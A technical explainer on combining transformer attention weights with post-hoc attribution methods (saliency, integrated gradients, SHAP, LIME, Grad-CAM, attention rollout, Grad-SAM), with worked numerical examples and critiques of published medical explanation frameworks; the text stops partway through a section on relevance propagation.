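# Hybrid explanations: combining attention with saliency, SHAP and class activation maps, and what to do when they disagree

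## Attention, saliency, SHAP and class activation maps

A hybrid explanation combines two kinds of evidence about why a machine-learning model made a prediction. One is a signal from inside the model, most often the attention weights of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models and many image classifiers. The other is the output of a separate tool run on the trained model, such as a saliency map, SHAP values or a class activation map. Both assign an importance score to each word, pixel or table column, but the highest-scoring features often differ between the two.

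In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) explained one prediction of a sentiment classifier in seven ways: with two summaries of the attention weights, with four scores computed from gradients, and with LIME, a tool that tests the effect of deleting words. Both attention summaries put the word *popular* first, but none of the other five methods did. All seven gave *questionable* a high score, but only LIME and one of the gradient scores showed that it pushed the prediction towards "negative". A reader who saw only the attention weights would therefore understand the model differently from one who saw only LIME. Neither tool had malfunctioned; the results differ because the methods compute different quantities from the same network.

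### Intrinsic and post-hoc explanations

An intrinsic explanation is a signal, usually attention weights, that the model computes while making its prediction and that people read as an explanation. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a trained model. The distinction doesn't determine which kind is more accurate.

Most post-hoc tools produce attributions, which are scores meant to measure how much each input feature mattered to one prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the standard definition in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Let $F$ be the function that the network computes, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ the input, and $x'$ a baseline input that represents the absence of the features, such as a black picture for an image network. An attribution is a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction $F(x)$,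 relative to $x'$. They defend the baseline by analogy with blame, since people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without the cause.

An attribution is one kind of explanation; others include rules and similar examples from the training data. It is also weaker than a causal claim. In their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that most attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that few studies state those assumptions.

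Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model used, and plausibility is how well it matches what people expect or what experts marked. A faithful explanation can be implausible, as a picture of a cabbage butterfly in Sundararajan and colleagues' paper illustrates. Their method highlighted pixels on the leaf under the butterfly as well as on the butterfly itself. This would lower its score on a test that measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box drawn around the object. But the leaf may well have helped the network recognise the butterfly, in which case the heatmap is more faithful than a more plausible one that leaves out the leaf.

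### Attention weights

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the network computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the form of attention now in general use, scaled dot-product attention. For one query $q$, the weight on token $t$ and the resulting output are

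$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q^\top k_t / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_u \exp(q^\top k_u / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t,$$

where $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the key and value of token $t$ and $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. With all queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, the same operation reads $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$. The softmax, the exponential step in the formula, turns any list of numbers into non-negative weights that sum to one. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops the dot products from growing with the length of the vectors, which would leave the softmax with gradients too small for training.

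An attention weight of 0.3 means that the token's value vector gets 30 per cent of the weight in an average. The weight is never negative, so it cannot show whether a word is evidence for or against a label. It is also not specific to any label, because the network computes its attention weights once and they stay the same whichever class the user asks about.

Every token has its own query and so its own row of attention weights, and a user has to decide which row to read. In classifiers, this is usually the row for the classification token, an extra token at the start of the sequence whose final state feeds the classifier. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied this design to images in the Vision Transformer. The model cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into square patches of side $P$ and treats each of the $HW/P^2$ patches as a token. A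 512 by 512 pixel image with 16-pixel patches therefore has 1,024 patch tokens. Attention in such a model gives a score for each patch but not for the individual pixels within it.

A transformer also has more than one set of attention weights, because each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. The large version of the Vision Transformer has 24 layers of 16 heads, so a single prediction produces 384 attention matrices. Lopardo and colleagues, whose model has one layer, took either the average or the maximum over heads and warn that the two can give very different explanations. For deeper models, a common choice is attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices across layers to trace how much of each input reaches the output position. Before multiplying, it averages each matrix with the identity matrix to account for the connections that carry a token's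 state past the attention step unchanged.

Vaswani and colleagues designed the mechanism for machine translation. They mention interpretability once in their comparison of attention with other layers, as a possible "side benefit".

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Saliency maps start from the output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned from a linear model, where the score of class $c$ for an image $I$ is $S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$ and the size of each entry of $w_c$ shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near one given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, with the gradient in the role of the weights:

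$$w = \left. \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} \right|_{I_0}.$$

Their map takes the absolute value of this gradient at each pixel and keeps the largest value across the colour channels. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network. A high value marks a pixel where a small change would move the class score a lot.

In text, the gradient for one token is a vector, because the network represents each token by an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Users reduce this vector to one score by taking its mean or its length. The length is never negative, so it loses the sign, just as the absolute value does for pixels. Gradient times input keeps the sign. It multiplies each feature by its gradient, $x_i \cdot \partial F/\partial x_i$, or, for a token, takes the dot product of the embedding and the gradient. In a linear model, the result is exactly what the feature adds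 to the score.

Gradient times input can be badly off in a deep network, because a gradient describes the function only near the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the counterexample of a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though only $x$ could have raised the output from 0 to 1.

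Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Write $p(s) = x' + s\,(x - x')$ for the point that lies a fraction $s$ of the way along this line. Feature $i$ then receives the attribution

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(p(s)\bigr)\, ds.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and zero on the second half. The integral is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, the full change in the output. Attributions always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness, so they are in the same units as the output. An attribution of −0.1 means that the feature accounts for a drop of 0.1 in the score relative to the baseline. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) makes the theoretical case that completeness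 gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. Plain gradients lack this property. The drawbacks are that the integral takes between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations in practice and that the result depends on the baseline.

### Shapley values, LIME and SHAP

Some methods use only the model's inputs and output, so they need no gradients. LIME deletes random subsets of the features, records the model's output each time and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions.

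SHAP rests on a solution from game theory to the problem of dividing a joint payoff among players. The players here are the features. To apply it one needs a value function $v(S)$, a rule that says what the model's output is when only the features in the subset $S$ are present. A frequent rule fills in the absent features with values from reference data and averages the outputs. With $d$ features forming the set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

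$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when all $d$ features are added in random order. So the Shapley value is the feature's average contribution over all possible orders.

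An example from Sundararajan and colleagues illustrates the averaging and shows that two reasonable methods can disagree even on a function of two inputs. The function is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, evaluated at $x = (1, 3)$ with a baseline of zero for both inputs. If $x_1$ is changed from its baseline first, the minimum stays at 0, and changing $x_2$ then raises it to 1, so $x_2$ is given all the credit. In the opposite order, $x_1$ is given all the credit. Shapley values average over the two orders, so each feature receives ½. Integrated gradients assign the whole 1 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input along the straight line from the baseline to $x$, and only the smaller input affects the minimum. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, concede that a preference for either answer is "somewhat subjective".

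*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) brought Shapley values into wide use under the name SHAP. Its starting point is that an explanation is itself a small model,

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Six existing methods, LIME among them, fit this form. They differ in how they arrive at the coefficients. The constant $\phi_0$ is the base value, the output one expects without any information about the features, and the SHAP values account for the distance from there to the actual prediction. Suppose a credit model gives applicants a default risk of 20 per cent on average and gives one applicant 35 per cent. Her SHAP values, one for each column of her application, then sum to 15 percentage points, and some of them may be negative.

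Computing Shapley values exactly requires evaluating all $2^d$ subsets of features. With 20 features, that is about a million subsets, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact evaluation generally infeasible beyond this point. In most uses, SHAP values are therefore estimates. KernelSHAP, the version that works for any model, evaluates a sample of subsets and fits $g$ to the outputs by weighted regression. The weights favour very small and very large subsets, where the effect of one feature is easiest to isolate. With these weights, a regression over all subsets would return the exact Shapley values. For ensembles of decision trees, however, TreeSHAP uses the trees' structure to compute exact values quickly.

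### Class activation maps

Class activation maps belong to convolutional networks, image models that slide small learned filters across a picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing where in the picture its pattern occurs. The original method, CAM, applies to networks that average each of the last feature maps over the whole grid and pass the averages to a linear classifier. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of map $k$ at position $(i, j)$, $Z$ for the number of positions and $w^c_k$ for the classifier's weight on map $k$ for class $c$. Leaving out a constant, the class score is

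$$f_c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \Bigl( \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij} \Bigr).$$

The expression in the large brackets is the class activation map. It has one value per grid position, and in this architecture the average of those values is the class score.

Few networks end in exactly this way. Grad-CAM extends the idea to other convolutional networks by taking the weights from gradients:

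$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl( \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij} \Bigr), \qquad \alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

Here $\alpha^c_k$ is a weight on a feature map, not an attention weight. On a network of the original type, the gradient at every position is $w^c_k / Z$, so Grad-CAM reproduces CAM up to a constant factor, except that the ReLU sets negative regions to zero. On other networks, the map no longer adds up to the score. Both maps are coarse. ResNet-50, a standard image network, reduces a 224 by 224 pixel image to a final 7 by 7 grid, and the smooth heatmaps in publications are enlargements of such grids.

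The table sets the signals side by side. "Class-specific" means that the numbers change when the user asks about a different class.

| Signal | What it scores | Sign | Class-specific | Passes through the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | tokens or patches | non-negative | no | one forward |
| Saliency map | pixels or tokens | non-negative | yes | one forward, one backward |
| Gradient times input | pixels, tokens or columns | signed | yes | one forward, one backward |
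| Integrated gradients | pixels, tokens or columns | signed | yes | 20 to 300 |
| LIME | words, image regions or columns | signed | yes | many |
| SHAP | columns, tokens or patches | signed | yes | many, except for trees |
| CAM | cells of the last feature map | signed | yes | one forward |
| Grad-CAM | cells of a late feature map | non-negative | yes | one forward, one backward |

The table alone shows some disagreements. An attention map and a set of SHAP values cannot agree on sign, because attention has no sign. A Grad-CAM map and a saliency map of the same image differ in resolution, regardless of what they highlight.

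### Three forms of hybrid explanation

A hybrid explanation uses both an intrinsic signal and a post-hoc method to explain a model's prediction. In the simplest form, the developer presents the results side by side, for instance by showing a doctor a diagnostic model's attention weights next to its SHAP values. The user then has to reconcile the two explanations.

A developer can also merge the signals into one score. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) take the gradient of the class score with respect to each attention weight, set negative gradients to zero, and multiply each weight by its gradient. They average the products over layers and heads and use the result as the value function for a Shapley calculation. The user sees one list of scores and can't tell whether the signals conflicted.

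In the remaining form, the map is part of the network. The model computes a heatmap, often a class activation map, and multiplies its features by it before the final classification, so a different map could change the prediction. The heatmap is then an intrinsic signal, although the method for computing it began as a separate tool.

In this literature, "hybrid" can also describe an architecture. Dosovitskiy and colleagues use it for a transformer that takes its tokens from the feature maps of a convolutional network instead of from raw patches. Such networks lend themselves to hybrid explanations because, with one token per grid cell, attention and Grad-CAM can score the same cells.

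One reason to combine the two sources is that attention adds little computation. The network has already computed its attention weights by the time it makes a prediction, while SHAP may need thousands more runs of the network. Eggen and colleagues also argue that an explanation should use the mechanisms known to be central to the model. They acknowledge in the same paper that attention weights do not directly determine the output, and researchers still dispute whether the weights explain predictions at all.

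Post-hoc scores take the model's output into account, which attention weights alone do not. Lopardo and colleagues derived this for their one-layer model, whose score is the average over heads of $W \sum_t \alpha_t v_t$, where $W$ is the final linear layer. Their formulas for the gradient scores and for LIME both contain $W$, while the attention weights are only the $\alpha_t$. A word such as *popular* can therefore have the largest attention weight and still add nothing to the score, if the final layer maps its value vector to zero.

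## Running post-hoc tools beside an attention model

Side-by-side explanations present a model's attention weights alongside the output of one or more post-hoc tools, without changing the trained model. Many published examples come from medicine, where models often take both a scan and a patient record as input.

### From model to display

The developer first runs the model on one input and saves the prediction and the attention weights, then chooses which layers, heads and rows of the attention to read. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviews 55 papers on attention models, most of which handle several types or streams of data. Many of these papers use only the last layer or average over the heads. Some show attention maps without stating how they combined the heads, so others can't reproduce the maps.

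The developer then gives the same input to the post-hoc tool and chooses which output to explain, which features to score and, for SHAP, what replaces an absent feature. If attention scores whole hospital visits and SHAP scores single laboratory values, the developer can match the two sets of scores only after adding up the SHAP values for each visit.

Even when the features match, the units differ, and a Grad-CAM map often has a coarser grid. For signals such as heart traces, Francis and Darr (2025), in *Interpretable AI for Time-Series*, interpolate a Grad-CAM map to the resolution of an attention map, normalise both and combine them. They also align the maps in time with dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses one series to fit another. Warping the heatmaps themselves can move two separate peaks to the same place and hide a real disagreement. Their two maps also come from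 different networks, so a difference between the maps may only mean that the networks work differently.

Rescaling can decide whether two tools agree. Suppose a model uses three columns of a patient record, with these scores for one prediction:

| | Blood pressure | Age | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| SHAP value | +0.02 | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| SHAP, absolute values scaled to sum to one | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
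| SHAP, negatives set to zero, then scaled | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |

SHAP ranks age first when absolute values are used, but ranks blood pressure first, as attention does, when negative values are set to zero as in Grad-CAM. The display should show the raw SHAP values as well as the scaled bars, so that a user can tell that age lowered the prediction and that the largest effect was only 0.10.

### Health records and tables

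RETAIN, a 2016 model for health records, has two levels of attention, one that assigns importance to past visits and one that assigns it to the clinical variables within each visit (Inha, Vali and colleagues, *T-MoXAI*, 2026). A developer who adds SHAP can treat every variable at every visit as a feature. Both methods then score, for example, the blood pressure reading from March, and their scores can disagree. Some of the difference may be sampling error, because even ten visits with twenty variables each make 200 features, far too many for exact Shapley values.

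TabNet is a neural network for tables that selects columns with learned masks. Kibria and colleagues describe a system that predicts how far part of the temporal lobe has shrunk. A Vision Transformer summarises brain scans, and TabNet classifies the merged image and table features. The system's developers used TabNet's own importance scores to find the most influential table columns. SHAP would be easy to add and would score the same columns. For the scan, however, both methods would score abstract features computed by the transformer, which don't correspond to places in the brain, so explaining the scan takes another tool.

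### Scans with clinical variables

Al-bakri, Bejuri and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Explainable AI Framework (HXAI) for Accurate and Interpretable Diagnosis*, use SHAP for the clinical features and Grad-CAM for the MRI scan. Their system classifies people as having Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or normal cognition. It takes clinical features, such as age and the score on a short cognitive test, and one MRI slice that shows the lateral ventricles, fluid-filled spaces that enlarge in Alzheimer's disease. ResNet-50 turns the slice into 2,048 numbers, four classifiers make predictions from the features, and a logistic regression combines their predictions. The user sees the diagnosis, the model's confidence, the SHAP values, the Grad-CAM heatmap and a short text. The paper describes no attention layer and combines the two post-hoc tools "only at the presentation level", so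 the system is not a hybrid in the strict sense.

Al-bakri and colleagues tested each tool separately. When they removed the features that SHAP ranked highest, the model's accuracy fell from 98.62 to 43.98 per cent. For Grad-CAM, they measured the overlap between the heatmap and a box around the region that should matter, and report an accuracy of 58.16 per cent. (The journal corrected the article in March 2026.) The removal test concerns faithfulness and the box test concerns plausibility, so the figures don't show which tool is better. The removal test also has no control in which the same number of randomly chosen features is removed.

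They describe the SHAP results inconsistently, with education contributing only marginally in one passage but being among the most influential features for the Alzheimer's class in another.

It is also unclear which output the heatmap explains. The classifiers include random forests and other tree ensembles, and Grad-CAM's gradients cannot pass through these, so the heatmap presumably explains a class score from the image network. However, the user sees it next to the whole ensemble's diagnosis.

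In *Explainable multi-modal deep learning for transparent cancer diagnosis*, Dash, Bewoor and colleagues (2026) present a cancer diagnosis model, using 3,842 images from 2,917 patients. One branch encodes the image, another encodes the clinical variables, and cross-attention joins them, with queries from one type of data and keys and values from the other. According to the method section, they apply Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, and attention rollout to the image, and SHAP to the clinical variables.

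Dash and colleagues claim that the fusion step aligns the image explanation with the clinical one. Their evidence is one example, in which the Grad-CAM++ heatmap covers the tumour and SHAP highlights known risk factors. Each explanation fits what a doctor would expect, but a model whose two branches never interacted could produce the same pair. Dash and colleagues also planned to test both tools for stability and faithfulness, but they describe the results in phrases such as "strong correlation stability" and give no numbers. They report no results for attention rollout, although it explains the same image as Grad-CAM++ and could have contradicted it.

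The fusion weights may not be informative either. In the paper's equations, the image supplies the query and the clinical record supplies the key and the value. If the encoded record is a single vector, there is only one key, so its softmax weight is 1 for every patient.

### Sequences of images and measurements

Inha and colleagues designed T-MoXAI for sequences in which every time point has an image and a row of measurements. They applied it to 1,502 fertility treatment records, with two to eight visits per patient, and to 4,000 wheat plots, where the task was to predict yield. Its transformer receives one token for each image and each row of measurements, plus a classification token.

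The explanation has three levels:

- **Time:** Shapley values show which visits mattered. A feature is a whole visit, and a learned mask token stands in for an absent one. Up to five visits, the computation is exact and covers at most 32 subsets; for longer sequences it relies on sampling.
- **Type of data:** At the important visits, attention shows whether the image or the measurements mattered more. The score is the attention from the classification token to each of the two, averaged over all layers and heads.
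- **Features:** Grad-CAM highlights parts of the image, and integrated gradients score the individual measurements.

Only the Shapley values were tested for faithfulness. On the fertility data, masking the three highest-ranked visits lowered the AUC by 0.042, while masking three random visits lowered it by 0.027. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and the full model reached only 0.660, where chance is 0.5. A gap of 0.015 is small for a test set of at most about 225 records. The test is also weak for short sequences, because masking three visits in a three-visit record removes everything regardless of the ranking. The wheat result is clearer. Masking the top three time points raised the mean squared error by 0.112, while masking random ones raised it by 0.018.

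The attention scores had no such test, though one would be useful. During training, Inha and colleagues added a term that encourages diverse attention patterns, to stop the model from focusing on single dominant features, so the weights reflect this term as well as the task. Their results offer a rough check. The wheat model explained 0.8 per cent of the variance in yield with images alone and 23.5 per cent with measurements alone, so attention that strongly favoured the images would be suspect.

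### Which tools can contradict each other

Two tools can directly conflict only if they score the same features for the same output of the same model. A SHAP value for age and a heatmap of a brain scan, for example, have no features in common, so they cannot directly conflict.

In *RobustDRNet*, Khokhar, Pentangelo and colleagues apply six explanation tools to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Five of them (Grad-CAM++, integrated gradients, attention rollout, SHAP and LIME) can score regions of the photograph. The sixth, TCAV, measures how sensitive the model is to a concept such as a type of lesion. The model combines two convolutional networks with a Vision Transformer, and attention rollout can only describe the transformer. Its map may therefore differ from a heatmap of a convolutional branch without either being wrong.

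| Framework | Tools | Features in common | Direct conflict possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-bakri and colleagues | SHAP and Grad-CAM | none | no |
| Dash and colleagues | SHAP and Grad-CAM++ | none | no |
| Dash and colleagues | attention rollout and Grad-CAM++ | image regions | yes |
| Inha and colleagues | Shapley values and attention | visits, after adding the attention to both tokens of a visit | yes |
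| Khokhar and colleagues | integrated gradients and SHAP | image regions | yes |

Neither Dash et al. nor Inha et al. report a comparison for the pairs of explanations that could have conflicted. For T-MoXAI, the comparison would take almost no extra work, since the attention weights and Shapley values are already available.

Explanations of different inputs can still look contradictory. The clinical table in the Alzheimer's system includes whole-brain volume, which comes from an MRI scan. SHAP might show that a patient's brain volume counts against Alzheimer's disease while the heatmap highlights enlarged ventricles. Both explanations can be right, because the model may treat the volume as evidence against the disease and the scan as evidence for it.

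### How developers evaluate their explanations

The review by Kibria and colleagues, which covers papers published between January 2020 and January 2024, suggests that the gaps in the frameworks above are typical. Attention-based methods were the most common, at 34.6 per cent, while uses of SHAP and LIME on several types of data remained limited. Of the 81 uses of an evaluation method that the review counts, 47 were qualitative, such as a discussion of whether a few heatmaps looked sensible, and only three were quantitative studies with people. In one of these three, people rated explanations of text similarity. In the other two, they mainly judged the quality of summaries or answers.

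Another 18 fall under "faithfulness", but the review's definition includes scores for how closely a generated explanation matches a text written by a person, which is plausibility in the terms used here. So fewer than 18 test explanations against the model's actual behaviour. None of the objective methods measured how the types of data interact.

The review also describes a more informative design. Treviso and colleagues, who worked on estimating machine translation quality, applied attention, gradients, combinations of the two, and a method that leaves out one word at a time. They scored all the methods on the same words, using the same labels for which words contain translation errors, so the scores are comparable.

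Khokhar and colleagues, in contrast, tested SHAP differently from the heatmaps, so their results do not show whether it is better. They compared the heatmaps with lesions marked by experts, and the average intersection over union, which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover, was 0.06 for Grad-CAM++ and about 0.10 for integrated gradients. If the heatmap and the lesions were equally large, a value of 0.06 would mean that they shared about 11 per cent of their area. Part of the reason for the low overlap is that retinal lesions can be tiny and Grad-CAM++ maps are coarse. For SHAP, they deleted important regions and found that the score dropped by 0.25.

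### Does a second tool add evidence?

Al-bakri and colleagues write that their combination keeps "the same interpretability accuracy but improving consistency", but they give no measure of consistency. Dash and colleagues report that radiologists felt more confident when they had explanations of both inputs than when they had only the image explanation. Their assessment was small and qualitative, and confidence can rise even when an explanation is wrong.

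A second tool supports the first only if agreement is more likely when the first is right than when it is wrong. Let $R$ mean that the first tool has correctly named the feature the model relied on most, and let $A$ mean that the second tool names the same feature. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(R \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(A \mid R)\,P(R) + P(A \mid \text{not } R)\,(1 - P(R))}.$$

Suppose the first tool is right 60 per cent of the time, and the second agrees with it in 80 per cent of the cases where it is right and 20 per cent of the cases where it is wrong. Agreement then raises the probability that the first tool is right from 60 to 86 per cent. If the tools share a flaw and the second agrees in 70 per cent of the cases where the first is wrong, the probability rises only to 63 per cent. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ use the same feature maps, so their agreement is weak evidence that those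 maps reflect the model's decision. A method that removes words or image regions and measures the change in output works differently from attention, so its agreement with attention is stronger evidence. It still needs its own test because it may rely on unrealistic inputs.

Tools that explain different inputs cannot be compared for agreement, but they can still be useful because they cover parts of the input that the first tool left out. In one fertility case that T-MoXAI predicted correctly, the Shapley values identified a visit in the middle of the cycle as the most influential, while Grad-CAM highlighted areas outside the main anatomical structures in the ultrasound image. Inha and colleagues suggest that the model may have used context or an image artefact. The heatmap gave a new reason to doubt the model, without confirming or refuting the Shapley values. One could investigate this doubt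 by covering the highlighted area and seeing whether the prediction changes.

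## Merging attention, gradients and Shapley values into one score

The simplest methods combine the attention matrices of several layers into one score per token. Others multiply attention by gradients, which makes the result specific to the class the user asks about, and some then use Shapley values to divide that result among the tokens.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

By the last attention layer of a deep transformer, the state at each position contains information from many tokens, so a large weight on the position of *not* may have little to do with the word *not*. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposes two ways to trace the weights back to the input, attention rollout and attention flow.

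Take a model with two tokens and two layers. Row $i$ of each matrix holds the weights that position $i$ uses to average over the positions below it:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Rollout first averages each matrix with the identity matrix, which represents the existing state that bypasses attention:

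$$\tilde A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tilde A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It then multiplies the results:

$$\tilde A_2 \tilde A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.62 & 0.38 \\ 0.375 & 0.625 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the first output position, the last layer puts a weight of 0.8 on position 2, so a user who reads only that layer would pick token 2 as the most important. Rollout gives token 1 the higher score, 0.62. Most of this, $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$, comes from the path that stays at position 1 throughout, and the other 0.08 comes from the path through position 2.

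The reversal depends on the identity matrix. Without it, the product of $A_2$ and $A_1$ still ranks token 2 above token 1, by 0.52 to 0.48, and token 1 ranks higher only once the identity's share exceeds one sixth. A share of one half would be right if the attention output and the existing state always contributed equally, but their sizes vary from layer to layer.

Attention flow treats the same averaged weights as capacities. A path can carry only as much as the edge with the least capacity allows, and a token's score is the largest total amount that can flow between it and the output position. Token 1 can send 0.6 through position 1 and 0.2 through position 2, for a score of 0.8. Token 2 can send 0.1 and 0.4, for a score of 0.5, so flow scores don't sum to one.

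Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and attention flow on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and recorded the effect on the prediction. They then ranked the words by that effect and compared this with their ranking by attention. In the last layer, the average rank correlation over 2,000 sentences was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Raw attention in the first layer, where each position still stands for one word, reached 0.69, so rollout was barely better than using raw attention from that layer. On a sentiment classifier, where they compared attention with gradients instead, all three correlations in the last layer were between 0.09 and 0.14.

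Such weak results arise partly because rollout leaves out the value vectors, the normalisation steps and the feed-forward layers between the attention layers. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) list these omissions in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*. They also show that the rows of a rollout matrix tend to become alike as the network gets deeper. In the example above, half the summed difference between the two rows is 0.7 after one layer and 0.245 after two. If the rows become nearly equal, rollout gives almost the same scores for every output position. In transformers that predict age from blood measurements, they found that rollout and an approximation to SHAP agreed on some of the top features but only weakly on the whole ranking. They use rollout to describe how attention spreads information, not as a faithful attribution.

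In text generators, each position can attend only to earlier tokens. Abnar and Zuidema warn that this biases both rollout and flow towards the start of the text unless the user corrects for it. *AtMan* (2023) reports a mean average precision of 23.1 for an adapted form of rollout on a question-answering dataset, against 73.7 for its own method.

### Multiplying attention by its gradient

Like attention weights, rollout and flow are not class-specific. If a photograph shows a dog and a cat, they give the same explanation for "dog" as for "cat". Gradients remove this limitation because the gradient of a class score with respect to an attention weight differs between classes.

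In a classifier with one layer and one head, the class score is $\sum_t \alpha_t s_t$, where $s_t$ is the number that the final layer computes from the value vector of token $t$. The gradient with respect to $\alpha_t$ is $s_t$, so attention times gradient is exactly what the token adds to the score. Suppose a sentiment classifier reads three words, and its score for "negative" is its score for "positive" with the sign reversed:

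| Word | Attention | Gradient for "positive" | Product | Positive part, "positive" | Positive part, "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dull | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| charming | 0.2 | +1 | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Attention alone ranks *film* first, although that word adds nothing to either score. The products sum to −0.4, so the model predicts "negative". The last two columns keep only the positive products and highlight a different word for each class.

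Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, apply this idea to BERT, a transformer for text classification. With $L$ layers, $H$ heads and $N$ tokens, the score of token $i$ for class $c$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{LHN} \sum_{\ell, h, j} A^{\ell h}_{ji} \, \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left( \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^{\ell h}_{ji}} \right),$$

where $A^{\ell h}_{ji}$ is the weight that position $j$ puts on position $i$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. A token scores highly if it has large attention weights and if a further increase in those weights would raise the class score.

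The ReLU discards negative gradients before the sum. Barkan and colleagues found that many of BERT's attention weights are close to zero and have negative gradients, and that together these can cancel the few positive terms. To test the ReLU, they kept only the top-ranked words of each text, masked the rest and measured how well BERT still classified the text. On AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy, at most 1) was 0.778 without the ReLU and 0.921 with it. On IMDb film reviews, it rose from 0.743 to 0.949. Positive gradients without attention weights reached 0.911 on AG News and 0.946 on IMDb, so nearly all of the gain came from discarding negative gradients, and multiplying by attention added at most 0.01.

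The ReLU discards evidence against the class. In the table, the explanation for "positive" contains only *charming*, so a user cannot tell that *dull* outweighed it. The ReLU can also change the order of supporting words. If a word contributes +0.6 through one head and −0.5 through another, its net contribution is 0.1, but its score before averaging is 0.6, so it would rank above a word that contributes +0.3 through a single head. A test that keeps the top words and masks the rest hardly penalises the omission of opposing words, so good results on it do not show that omitting them is harmless.

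Grad-SAM was also not always better than plain attention. Barkan and colleagues masked the top 20 per cent of words instead of keeping them, so a larger fall in accuracy indicates a better explanation. On AG News, accuracy fell by 0.14 for Grad-SAM and by 0.177 for attention from the classification token. On short film reviews, Grad-SAM did better, with a fall of 0.195 compared with 0.165 for attention.

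The gradient is also computed as if each attention weight could change alone, but the softmax forces the weights to sum to one. In the three-word example, moving attention to *film* from the other two words, in proportion to their weights, would raise the score for "positive" toward zero, yet attention times gradient still gives *film* a score of zero.

### Relevance propagation

Grad-SAM adds up the scores at each position over all layers, so it treats position 5 in the tenth layer as if it still represented only the fifth word. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) avoids this by combining gradients with rollout's multiplication across layers. It also replaces the attention weights with relevance scores that take the rest of the network into account.

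Relevance propagation starts with a relevance of 1 at the chosen class and passes it back through the network. Each input to a layer receives a share in proportion to its contribution, and the total should stay constant. Two parts of a transformer cause trouble:

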